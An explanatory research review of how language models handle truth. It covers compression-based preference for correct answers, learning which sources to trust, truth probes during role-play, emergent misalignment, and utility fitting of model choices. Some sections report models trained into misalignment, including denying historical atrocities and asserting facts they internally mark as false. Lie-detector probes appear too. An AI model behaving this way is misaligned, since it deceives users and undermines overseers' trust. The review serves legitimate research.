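The best possible code uses −log₂ p bits to record an event that had probability p. A model's total log loss in bits is therefore the length of the file it could compress its training text to, so a model that predicts better also compresses better.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 multiplication problems of the form a × b, each answered correctly in one text and wrongly in another, and suppose the rule for multiplication takes 500 bits to state. Once a model has the rule, it needs no more bits for the 1,000 right answers. If each wrong answer is a random pick from 16 possibilities, no rule produces them, and recording them takes 4 bits each, or 4,000 bits in total. A network with limited capacity or training time should do better by learning to multiply than by memorising the errors. But if every wrong answer comes from multiplying a by b − 1 instead of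 b, a second rule of about the same length produces all of them, and the right answers are no longer easier to compress than the wrong ones.

If the writers who make mistakes choose between two false rules with equal probability, the model needs one extra bit per wrong answer to record which rule they used. With ten equally likely rules, it needs about 3.3 bits. Truth's advantage should therefore grow with the number of false rules.

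Experiments with junk text support the premise that random material uses up a network's capacity. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), networks trained on text that was seven-eighths junk resembling random facts stored significantly less useful knowledge unless they trained for much longer. Highly repetitive junk did no harm. Junk also does less harm to larger networks. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes adding random text, or documents with their words shuffled, to ordinary web pages. Large enough networks eventually did as well with the junk as without it, but a network with 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) did not.

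### One wrong answer or all of them

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the argument on networks trained from scratch, with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The main corpus contains 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the texts shows which is right. For example, one text correctly simplifies 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, and another gives 2x + 11.

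Comparing the probabilities that a network gives to the right answer and to the wrong answer from the corpus overstates its preference for truth when the error could have taken several forms. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are right and the other half are split evenly among five wrong answers. A network that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the right answer 50% and each wrong answer 10%. The right answer is then five times as likely as any single wrong one, although the network has no preference for truth.

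| Possible wrong answers | Probability of the right answer | Probability of each wrong answer | Right answer's share against one wrong answer | Right answer's share against all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 91% | 50% |

The last column shows the measure Krestnikov adopted in the revised version. A program lists every wrong answer the error generator could have produced, and the score is the right answer's share of the total probability given to it and the listed wrong answers. A network that copies frequencies scores 50% however many errors are possible.

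Only a score above 50% clearly shows a preference. A score below 50% could also come from a network that can't do the maths and so spreads its probability over wrong answers. Krestnikov checked this by training networks on correct solutions only, for which the ideal score is 100%. The network with 86 million parameters scored 99.7%, but the one with 3.5 million scored 64%.

Answer length also affects the scores, because a network's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so shorter answers tend to be more probable. One of Krestnikov's false rules expands a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, one character shorter than the correct 6x + 15. Before correcting for length, the right answer's share against consistent false rules was 43.5% to 48.8% in the main corpus, which might look like a slight preference for falsehood.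 In the table below, the scores for consistent rules and for the larger networks come only from problems where the right and wrong answers have the same length.

### What the networks preferred

| Wrong answers in the training text | Parameters | Right answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, main corpus | 86 million | 59.0% |
| Random errors, second corpus | 86 million | 59.4% |
| One consistent false rule, main corpus | 3.5 to 86 million | 46.7–49.3% |
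| One consistent false rule, second corpus | 3.5 to 86 million | 49.3–49.9% |
| Random errors, larger networks | 418 and 474 million | 56.8% and 54.9% |
| One consistent false rule, larger networks | 418 and 474 million | 50.2% and 49.9% |
| Errors that the network can learn to foresee | 418 million to 3.08 billion | about 44% |

When the errors are random, the right answer gets slightly more than its share. On the same 86-million-parameter networks, comparing it with only one wrong answer gave 77.6%, which exaggerates the excess above 50% about threefold. The network size at which a preference appears also varies. In the main corpus, the three smaller networks scored between 19% and 44%. In the second corpus, where each problem appears only once, either right or wrong, the preference was already present at 12 million parameters. For the larger networks, Krestnikov used a third set of problems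 and tested only on ones kept out of training, where an 86-million-parameter network scored 45.5%.

Log loss doesn't reward this preference. The best predictor of a corpus that is half wrong assigns the right answer a probability of 50%, and raising that to 59% increases the loss by about 0.02 bits per problem. The extra nine percentage points presumably arise because an imperfect network learns the rule better than it learns the spread of errors. Even without them, the right answer would be the most probable single answer, which affects what the networks write. When Krestnikov had 86-million-parameter networks produce their own solutions, those trained with random errors differentiated correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule.

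The preference for right answers also persists when random errors outnumber them. Krestnikov trained networks on corpora with four random errors for every right answer. A network that only copied these frequencies would give the right answer a probability of 20%, but the trained networks gave it 36%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the networks followed the majority instead. With 80% of solutions using the false rule, a small network gave the right answer the higher probability in fewer than 10% of problems. Each problem in that test has only one possible wrong answer, so the pairwise comparison is fair.

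The last row of the table comes from a more direct test of whether predictability is what matters. The wrong answer to a multiplication was always the right answer plus one of ten fixed amounts, and a digit computed from the problem determined which amount. Once a network has learned this scheme, it can predict which error a mistaken writer will make. Krestnikov used the same list of wrong answers to score these networks and the networks trained on random errors. The right answer's share fell from about 55% to about 44%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, the networks learned the scheme less well and the share rose back to about 50%.

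However, the experiment shows only that learnable errors remove the advantage of true answers, not that they make networks favour false ones. These networks still gave the right answer about twice the probability of the wrong answer that the scheme selected. Krestnikov also points out that the two groups trained on different problems, so the networks with the learnable scheme may have been less confident in the right answer for that reason.

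Krestnikov found an exception in another series of corpora, which varied how long a description the false answers needed. The simplest corpus used a single corrupted rule, which should have left the right answer's share at 50%, but it was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and about 63% in the two smallest networks. Right and wrong answers were almost the same length, so length can't explain the difference. Networks therefore sometimes favor the right answer over a consistent falsehood, although this was the only one of Krestnikov's single-rule corruptions where they did.

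### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the work made a stronger case for compression. Its main evidence came from a series of corpora in which mistaken writers chose at random among several false rules. The more false rules there were, the more often the right answer beat the wrong one, as the compression argument predicts. Scoring the same networks against all possible wrong answers removed the effect.

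| False rules for each kind of problem | How often the right answer beat one wrong answer | Right answer's share against all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The middle column jumps between one rule and two because two possible errors must then share the same half of the probability. The series that varied description length gave a similar result. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share was 55.6% with the shortest description and between 51% and 53% with the three longer ones, although it should have risen as the description got longer. Krestnikov also found that networks had seemed to prefer truth more strongly when an ordinary file-compression program compressed the right answers better than the wrong ones. For the corpora with several rules, this relationship disappears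 under the new measure.

Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism the experiments measured. The remaining finding is that sufficiently large networks assign lower probability to random errors but mostly not to consistent ones. The compression argument predicted this difference, but it also predicted a gradual change between the two, which didn't appear.

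A test on Wikipedia supports only half of the contrast between random and consistent errors. Krestnikov replaced names in some paragraphs, either at random or consistently, for example by changing every Paris to Rome. Networks trained on the consistent version gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of cases, close to the 50% expected without a preference. Networks trained on random replacements did so about 70% of the time, but no one can list every false paragraph that random replacement could produce, so this figure has the same flaw as the other pairwise scores. Krestnikov then tried paragraphs with a single name, where the alternatives could be listed. Each paragraph had about 2,800, so many that even networks trained on unaltered Wikipedia scored under 6%. It therefore remains unclear whether networks filter random errors out of ordinary prose.

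### Learning which sources to rely on

In Krestnikov's corpora, nothing identifies the writer. Real documents often have a name, web address or style that a model could use to learn which sources to rely on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by further training Pythia-2.8B, a base model, on texts that used invented names for famous people. One text might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, and another might ask what xyz did and answer "queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always matched the questions and answers, and those with the second never did.

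The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags, but without any questions to show which were right. The model answered questions about the new names better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model must have learned in the first round of training to absorb more from one source than from the other. It continued to do so in the second round, even though this brought no reward.

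The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with model size. A weak version appeared in small networks trained from scratch on a number puzzle. When the reliable tag was right only 95% of the time, the model absorbed the occasional false definitions with that tag more than the occasional true ones with the other tag, as a person might believe a misprint in a good newspaper. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a firm explanation. They also found that, on one kind of question, the model absorbed definitions with a new tag even better than those with the reliable tag.

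*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a related result from training models on two news sources that gave conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots. The training text also included descriptions that named no source but matched one of the two. Models learned to answer according to the source that these unattributed descriptions matched more often. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that both findings arise because the model infers a source's reliability as a hidden hypothesis. Reliability would then be a latent variable, like the writer's aims.

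A model that sees only text can judge a source's reliability only from the text itself. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. When a newspaper-style text and a novel-style text disagreed, the model gave the newspaper's version the higher probability 64% of the time. It also favoured texts with good spelling over those with bad. It had evidently learned in pre-training to give some kinds of writing more weight.

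To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers invented newspapers and varied how often other biographies agreed with them. The model came to favour the newspapers that agreed with the majority, including on people about whom there was no other evidence. It could also use the volume number of a single newspaper to tell reliable issues from unreliable ones. When the majority agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, the preference for newspaper style reversed. These results suggest that a model treats a source as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the corpus. That helps when errors are scattered, but if most texts repeat the same falsehood, the model learns to treat those that don't as unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

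Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put conflicting claims into the prompts of 13 models, which favoured claims from government and newspaper sources over those from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse this preference. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents that asserted false facts, some of which began with a notice that they were false. When asked, the models could identify such documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still changed what the models asserted. The notices weakened this effect only for the most outlandish claims. This work used models that could already answer as assistants, so it is weaker evidence about pre-training.

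### Rival doctrines in one network

We should expect Krestnikov's result for consistent rules from any learner. If half the texts in a corpus multiply a by b and the other half multiply a by b − 1, someone who has never seen arithmetic can't tell from the corpus which rule is true, because the two are about equally simple and equally common. To favour the true rule, the learner would need something else that distinguishes them.

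The logical consistency of correct answers doesn't seem to be enough to make a network favour them. In one of Krestnikov's corpora, the false rules made every addition one too large and every subtraction two too small, so adding 3 to 10 and then subtracting 3 would give 9. Despite this contradiction, a small network gave the right answer the higher probability only 49% of the time. Each rule was easy to predict separately, and training didn't penalise the conflict between them. The bookmaker's customer in the Dutch book argument loses money through this kind of inconsistency, but a predictor isn't penalised for reproducing it if the writers it imitates are inconsistent in a regular way.

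Evidence from the world might distinguish the rules, as diaries could show whether a full moon brings rain. Krestnikov tested this in the first version of the work by following some calculations with a count of real objects, so a writer using the false rule would predict 40 items for 10 × 5 and then count 50. The counts barely changed the network's preference. Its average loss was at most 0.0008 higher on wrong solutions than on right ones, compared with 0.0115 for random errors. The false rule always fell short by exactly the first number in the calculation, so the network could learn the shortfall as one more rule. Giving the mistaken writers a different excuse for each failed prediction made no difference either. Checks that tied a calculation to other areas of maths did help. With them, the smallest network preferred the right answer in 71% of comparisons, and the 86-million-parameter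 one did so in about 60%. Krestnikov didn't repeat this test with the revised measure.

The failure of the counts doesn't rule out a single world model. To predict the texts, a network has to expect a count of 50 whichever rule the writer uses, because writers in both groups count 50. When a test then includes 10 × 5 without showing who is writing, the best prediction splits the probability evenly between 50 and 40. Krestnikov measured only outputs, so the networks could have stored the count as a fact and the false rule as a habit of certain writers. Testing this would require probes like those that located a truth direction.

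Some evidence from inside models suggests that they can store conflicting facts separately. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four language models on biographies that sometimes gave one person two different universities. They compared GPT-2 XL with a copy trained on text without the contradictions. Both versions became steadily more confident through the middle layers, but in the last eight of 48 layers, the version trained on the contradictions became less confident, as if a second answer had appeared late. Strengthening a few components associated with the other university switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers found no common mechanism for resolving the conflicts. They suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that separate circuits retrieve each fact and that the prompt determines which one the model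 gives as its answer.

Systematic disagreement in a corpus weakens the inference from prediction to unified belief. A network can keep one answer despite scattered errors because the errors don't form a consistent alternative, but a doctrine with its own textbooks does. Astrologers disagree systematically with astronomers about how the planets affect people's lives, so a model must learn astrology to predict what astrologers write. It must likewise learn the tastes of both the swimmers and the hikers, which are steady enough to resemble two consistent rules.

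Training a model only to predict text favors regular patterns over irregular ones, whether they come from people's beliefs or their goals. If the model's beliefs are more unified than its goals, the reason must be that false doctrines conflict with the rest of the text in ways their followers can't predict. For example, an astrologer's forecasts fail irregularly, so a model predicts the following week's news better by ignoring them. A hiker's love of mountains involves no forecast that the news could contradict.

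## Whether a model's beliefs change when it plays a character

Pre-training may leave a model with one picture of the world and many sets of aims. If so, a model playing an astrologer should promise luck to people born under Jupiter and urge them to buy a horoscope, while its activations still represent the claim about Jupiter as false. Several groups tested this in 2026 by applying truth probes to models playing people with outdated or absurd opinions.

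All of these models had gone through post-training, so a mark that persists during role-play might reflect the assistant's opinions rather than a world model that all characters share.

### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen characters to play. Ten were historical people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a radio engineer of the 1930s. For each character, another language model wrote 240 false statements, 120 that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The statements Darwin would have believed include the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. Because all the statements are false, comparing the two sets separates the character's opinion from the truth.

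The researchers put the model into character in four ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the person's era, manner and knowledge. The second filled the prompt with up to 32 first-person answers about the person's life, without naming the person. The third fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. The fourth, character training, trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

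The role-play was convincing on the surface. When asked for a name, birthplace and occupation, the prompted model answered in character every time and the fine-tuned model 98% of the time. The biographical answers produced in-character replies only half the time.

To measure belief, the researchers set the probe's scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also adapted two tests of belief depth from *Believe It or Not*. Both begin with a conversation in which the model has apparently just made the false claim. In one, the user replies that many experts disagree, and a judge decides whether the model stands by the claim. In the other, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. For the aether, this might be whether light could cross a completely empty space.

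| Training | Probe shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row comes from harmful training and uses different statements, so it needs separate discussion.

The fine-tuned model talked like Darwin but readily gave up Darwin's errors, often while staying in character. When challenged, it defended 65% of the true statements that the character would also have accepted, so it wasn't simply giving in every time. It defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected. These results are close to what the thesis predicts.

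Character training fits less well. Besides defending most of the character's errors, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The size of the shift in its internal marking of true and false is uncertain. The figure of 0.12 is the shift in believed falsehoods relative to rejected ones at layer 30, but the original probe could not tell true from false at that layer when statements appeared in a chat format. At layer 56, where the original probe did work in that format, a retrained probe showed a shift of 0.20. The original probe gives 0.04 there, or 0.39 if the ends of its scale are reset for the new model.

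These shifts are all positive, so character training probably changed more than what the model says. But the training changed the model's weights, so even if every character shares one picture of the world, training on a Victorian's opinions could change that picture. A sharper test would ask the Darwin-trained model to play a modern physicist and check whether the aether claim returns to its old score.

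### Errors that suit the character

Even light role-play had an effect on the probe that the thesis doesn't predict. When the model played a character, the probe's scores fell for every kind of statement, including true ones, but they fell least for falsehoods the character would have believed. At layer 56, the difference between the two lists of falsehoods was 0.86 after a prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning, and was positive for all fifteen characters. These figures are in the probe's raw units, which are much smaller than those of the 0-to-1 scale. On that scale, the fine-tuned model's period beliefs scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths that the character also accepted.

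The truth score may have moved because the character's opinions affect what the model marks as true, or because the probe picks up something besides truth. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the model represents what is true separately from what a character believes. A second probe, trained to distinguish what a character would believe from what they would reject, was right 95% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is what we should expect from a predictor that stores both the facts and who gets them wrong, but it doesn't explain why the truth score moved at all. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probe may partly track how plausible a statement is as text, and a sentence about the aether is more plausible coming from Darwin.

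Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give good reason to take this worry seriously. They had three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, play characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The models wrote their own false answers. Sturgeon and colleagues instead put statements in the user's message, which leaves open whether the model would have made them. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed the assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the same character prompt, and measured how often a probe ranked the true answer higher.

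The probe most like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, trained on plain true and false statements, did this 61% of the time on Llama, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, the prompt required an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer to 7 + 6 appeared in round brackets while a wrong one appeared in square brackets. The same probe ranked the true answer higher only 7% of the time, so it was mostly tracking whether the answer followed the prompt's instructions. A false answer in role-play also follows the prompt's instructions, so such a probe could score a character's errors as "truer" without any change in what the model stores. However, von Klinski and colleagues read the probe at a layer earlier than 56, and the problem may be smaller at layer 56.

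To fix this, they added training examples in which the prompt orders the model always to answer "No", or always "Yes", when that answer is wrong, which separates the true answer from the obedient one. The new probe ranked the true answer higher 98% of the time during role-play, although it was trained only on examples about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. It did worst with fictional characters, at 89% for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The model may have more trouble keeping the real world separate from the wizard's, where "Is a winged horse a living animal?" has a different answer.

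This is the best evidence here that a model still internally marks the facts as true while playing a character who denies them. It isn't conclusive, because the assistant wrote the true answers and the character wrote the false ones, so the answers differ in tone as well as truth, and the probe may respond to both.

### Conversations that move the marks

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite. They used general facts to train a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones. To stop the probe from merely tracking expected behaviour, they included conversations in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model deliberately answers wrongly. They then fed the model a conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls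 itself a god. By the end, the probe was classifying false answers about the conversation's subject as true and true ones as false. Its classifications of answers about general science stayed roughly the same.

When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings changed back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not a change in the model's knowledge. That may be right, but the result still contradicts the prediction that role-play would leave the internal marking of truth unchanged.

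However, questions about consciousness are a poor test of the prediction. The right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" can depend on which character is answering, as it can for "Where were you born?" The chakra conversation is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the powers of chakras don't depend on who is talking.

Von Klinski and colleagues' probe also stayed above 90% on Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. They gave the model a one-line role and a single question, whereas in the chakra conversation the model made one strange claim after another. A long commitment to a position may change marks that a brief role does not. Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker changes when the strange content came in a science-fiction story the user had asked for, which suggests that the model's own part in the conversation matters.

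The probes may also differ in how much they detect approval instead of truth. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a probe trained to predict which tasks Gemma 3 27B would choose also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations. It scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones when the model was in its usual role, and 1.15 points above them when the model was playing an evil character. The thesis predicts this reversal for aims. But if a direction for "good" overlaps with a direction for "true", a truth probe could reverse for the same reason, without any change in the stored facts.

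### When the prompt decides what is true

Training on prediction can also teach a model to take its facts from the context. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) first tested Qwen3-8B, an assistant. When they put a false fact in its prompt, its answers sometimes went along with the fact but almost always attributed it to the prompt. They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through the model into words the model is inclined to produce. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often than when the prompt contained no false fact.

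They then trained the model to predict articles, textbook passages and other documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them invented. Each document stated its fact in a marked place at the start and treated it as true. Afterwards, the model could use a new false fact in that place as its own knowledge, and the lens showed no more words for falsity than for true facts. In separate runs on simple questions, the model did this in 9% of answers before the training and 86% after training on 10,000 facts. These beliefs were still shallower than those of a model trained only on documents about one false fact, since the model gave them up more often when a user objected.

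Each document in this training described one of many slightly different worlds, and the text at its start showed which one. Log loss rewarded the model for following that text, as it rewards a model for inferring whether a writer swims or hikes. A predictor should settle on one set of facts only if most of its documents describe the same world, as ordinary text mostly does. The experiment therefore supports the reasoning behind the thesis, but it also shows that training on prediction does not inherently favor a single world.

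### Bad character and false history

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice, after which 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. They then applied a truth probe to false statements on thirteen subjects.

| False statements | Probe shift towards "true" |
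|---|---|
| Denying historical atrocities | 0.29 |
| Praising people responsible for atrocities | 0.27 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.16 |
| Endorsing violence | 0.03 |
| Ordinary facts | 0.01 |

The 0.28 in the earlier table is the average of the top two rows, while the 56% of claims defended covers all thirteen subjects. The misaligned model also defended false statements about ordinary facts at high rates, though the probe marked them as false almost as firmly as before, so defending a claim is weak evidence of believing it. A general tendency to defend its own statements doesn't explain these rates, because the model defended only 35% of the true statements it had made.

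The shift on atrocities is a problem for the thesis. Medical advice has no obvious bearing on whether the Holocaust happened, yet training on it changed both the model's character and how it marked historical facts. The falsehoods in the advice can't be the whole explanation, because training a smaller model to write insecure code had a similar effect. An equal amount of training on answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, moved Llama's probe less. The original probe also showed a larger shift than the retrained one, so retraining did not create the effect.

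One explanation is that aims and beliefs go together in the training text. Writers who admire Hitler often deny his crimes, so evidence that a writer does one should raise the probability a predictor assigns to the other. Training that makes the model more like such writers could therefore also make it adopt their version of history, without changing its beliefs about facts that they and everyone else accept. That fits the shift of only 0.01 on ordinary facts. It also fits the view in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) that emergent misalignment changes a model's character and doesn't corrupt its knowledge in general. But if this explanation is right, what the model marks as true can change with its character on some factual questions, at least when training changes the weights.

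Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. They point out that misalignment rotated the truth direction much more than fine-tuned role-play did. But character training rotated it even more, so a large rotation isn't unique to misalignment.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that models can become misaligned while their beliefs stay accurate. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the wrong answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over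 60% after training on the worst.

They then changed twelve facts from the news, one at a time. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. Training on the second set caused less misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts. Among models trained on the first set, misalignment was worst where a probe still favoured the true version. The correlation was 0.96, with one clear exception, a fact about Pluto.

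A model that asserts something it represents as false resembles a liar, while one that has accepted the falsehood is mistaken. If the first kind of training teaches the model to be a liar, its character changes but its knowledge of the fact survives, as the thesis would predict. This needn't contradict the result on atrocities, because both changes could happen in one model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues probed the fact that the model was learning to misstate, while Sturgeon and colleagues probed history not in the training material.

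Misalignment may be an unreliable basis for conclusions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor properties of the training data and that internal measurements did not reliably change when behaviour did. But Sturgeon and colleagues found the largest shifts on the same two subjects in three models, which makes it less likely that their result is an accident.

### Characters who know too much

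A shared picture of the world can give characters knowledge they shouldn't have. Suppose a story mentions that the butler has hidden a key in a vase, and then a detective who saw nothing enters the room. A real detective would have no reason to look in the vase. But writers seldom mention a hidden key unless someone will find it, so a good predictor raises the probability that the detective looks there. It can do this without working out what the detective believes.

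Some people who broadly accept the simulator account argue that because writers leave out most irrelevant details, a predictor would learn to let one character's private knowledge influence what another says. Post-training could make this worse if it rewards right answers even from characters with no reason to know them, since the model would then learn that every character knows whatever it knows. The argument rests on examples rather than experiments, and its supporters accept that a predictor may learn to keep characters' knowledge separate if doing so improves its predictions.

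Leaks would suggest that the characters draw on a common store of information, which supports the part of the thesis about coherent world models. But some of that information is about how stories work. Expecting the detective to find the key makes sense in a novel but not in a real house, so a model's picture of what happens in text could be consistent and still be wrong about the world.

A model also seems to keep access to the same body of knowledge when it plays a character. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting, biographical examples and fine-tuning did not selectively lower the probe's scores for truths that the character would have rejected. A model playing Machiavelli can still represent the germ theory of disease as true. Whether the character avoids mentioning germs then depends on how well the model tracks what Machiavelli could have known.

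## Whether one utility function describes a model's choices

If training by prediction leaves a model with a conditional mixture of preferences, no single utility function should describe its choices in every context. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against this. It fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models and found a better fit in larger models. The paper concludes that these models have developed value systems that go beyond repeating biases in the training data. Later studies reproduced the basic result and looked for situations where it fails. Almost all of this evidence comes from post-trained assistants, so it is only indirect evidence of what prediction produces.

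### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders, then combined the answers into one percentage for each pair.

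To turn these percentages into utilities, they gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, as though the model drew a slightly different utility for it each time. If the draws follow bell curves, the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is the average utility, σ² is the variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. When two outcomes have the same average utility, the formula gives 50%. The probability approaches 100% as the gap between them grows relative to the noise.

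Suppose a model chooses the beach over the mountains 80% of the time, the mountains over the city 70% of the time, and the beach over the city 90% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, set every variance to 1/2, which makes the denominator 1. A probability of 80% then requires a utility gap of 0.84, and 70% requires a gap of 0.52. If the city has a utility of 0, the mountains have 0.52 and the beach has 1.36. With these utilities, the predicted probability of choosing the beach over the city is 91%, close to the 90% observed.

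Now suppose the model chooses the beach over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the beach, each 70% of the time. Each preference would require a utility gap of 0.52, but the three gaps must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three places the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, so the fitted utilities explain none of the model's preferences.

Choices among three outcomes are easy to fit. Fitting 500 outcomes is harder, because they form 124,750 pairs and the utility model has only 1,000 numbers to describe them. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models about a selection of these pairs, fitted utilities to some of the answers, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model. Larger language models were also more decisive, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with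 the 25% expected from random answers.

Some of their other results suggest more than a consistent ranking. They asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the winner of an election. Linear probes could also predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations, more accurately in larger models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

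These findings are evidence that the answers are not just noise. They are also evidence against Goldstein's expectation that models will choose in cycles, although turning a model into an assistant may give one ranking enough weight to prevent cycles.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions and picked one to answer. The set had 180 real questions from Quora and 20 "leisure" questions, which the researchers worked out backwards from what models write when they can write anything.

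More capable models chose in cycles less often, with a correlation of −0.67 between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of cycles. Some of this trend comes from position bias. Several of the weaker models tended to pick whichever option came first, which produces cycles when the order varies at random. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25 after the same filtering, which is indistinguishable from chance with 13 models.

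Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This makes sense for judging whether someone could exploit the model with a money pump. The filtered figures are more informative for the thesis about goals, since a habit of picking the first option is not a goal.

Nearly all the models liked the leisure questions best, and all 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was dull, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because developers have no obvious reason to train an assistant to prefer abstract reflection to fixing a user's computer. But they had no base models for comparison, so they could not tell which stage of training produced the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues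 found that the utilities of larger models are more alike, and suggest that overlapping pre-training text is the reason. Similar post-training at different companies could have the same effect.

### Making one outcome better or worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and had a language model turn each into a ladder by writing three worse and three better versions, changing only one property. One ladder might run from a severe recession to a very mild one. They kept 100 ladders whose steps another language model could put in the intended order.

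They then compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 unrelated statements, asking each model about each pair 20 times. This produced 3,000 curves per model. Each curve showed how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one statement as the outcome improved. A curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next.

| Model | Curves that passed, without reasoning | Curves that passed, with reasoning |
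|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all 16 model configurations was 59.5%. In the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model did best whether or not the models reasoned before answering, so consistency did not simply increase with size. But when two steps of the same ladder appeared together, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A model might therefore prefer step 5 to step 4, yet choose step 4 over some third outcome more often than it chooses step 5 over that same outcome.

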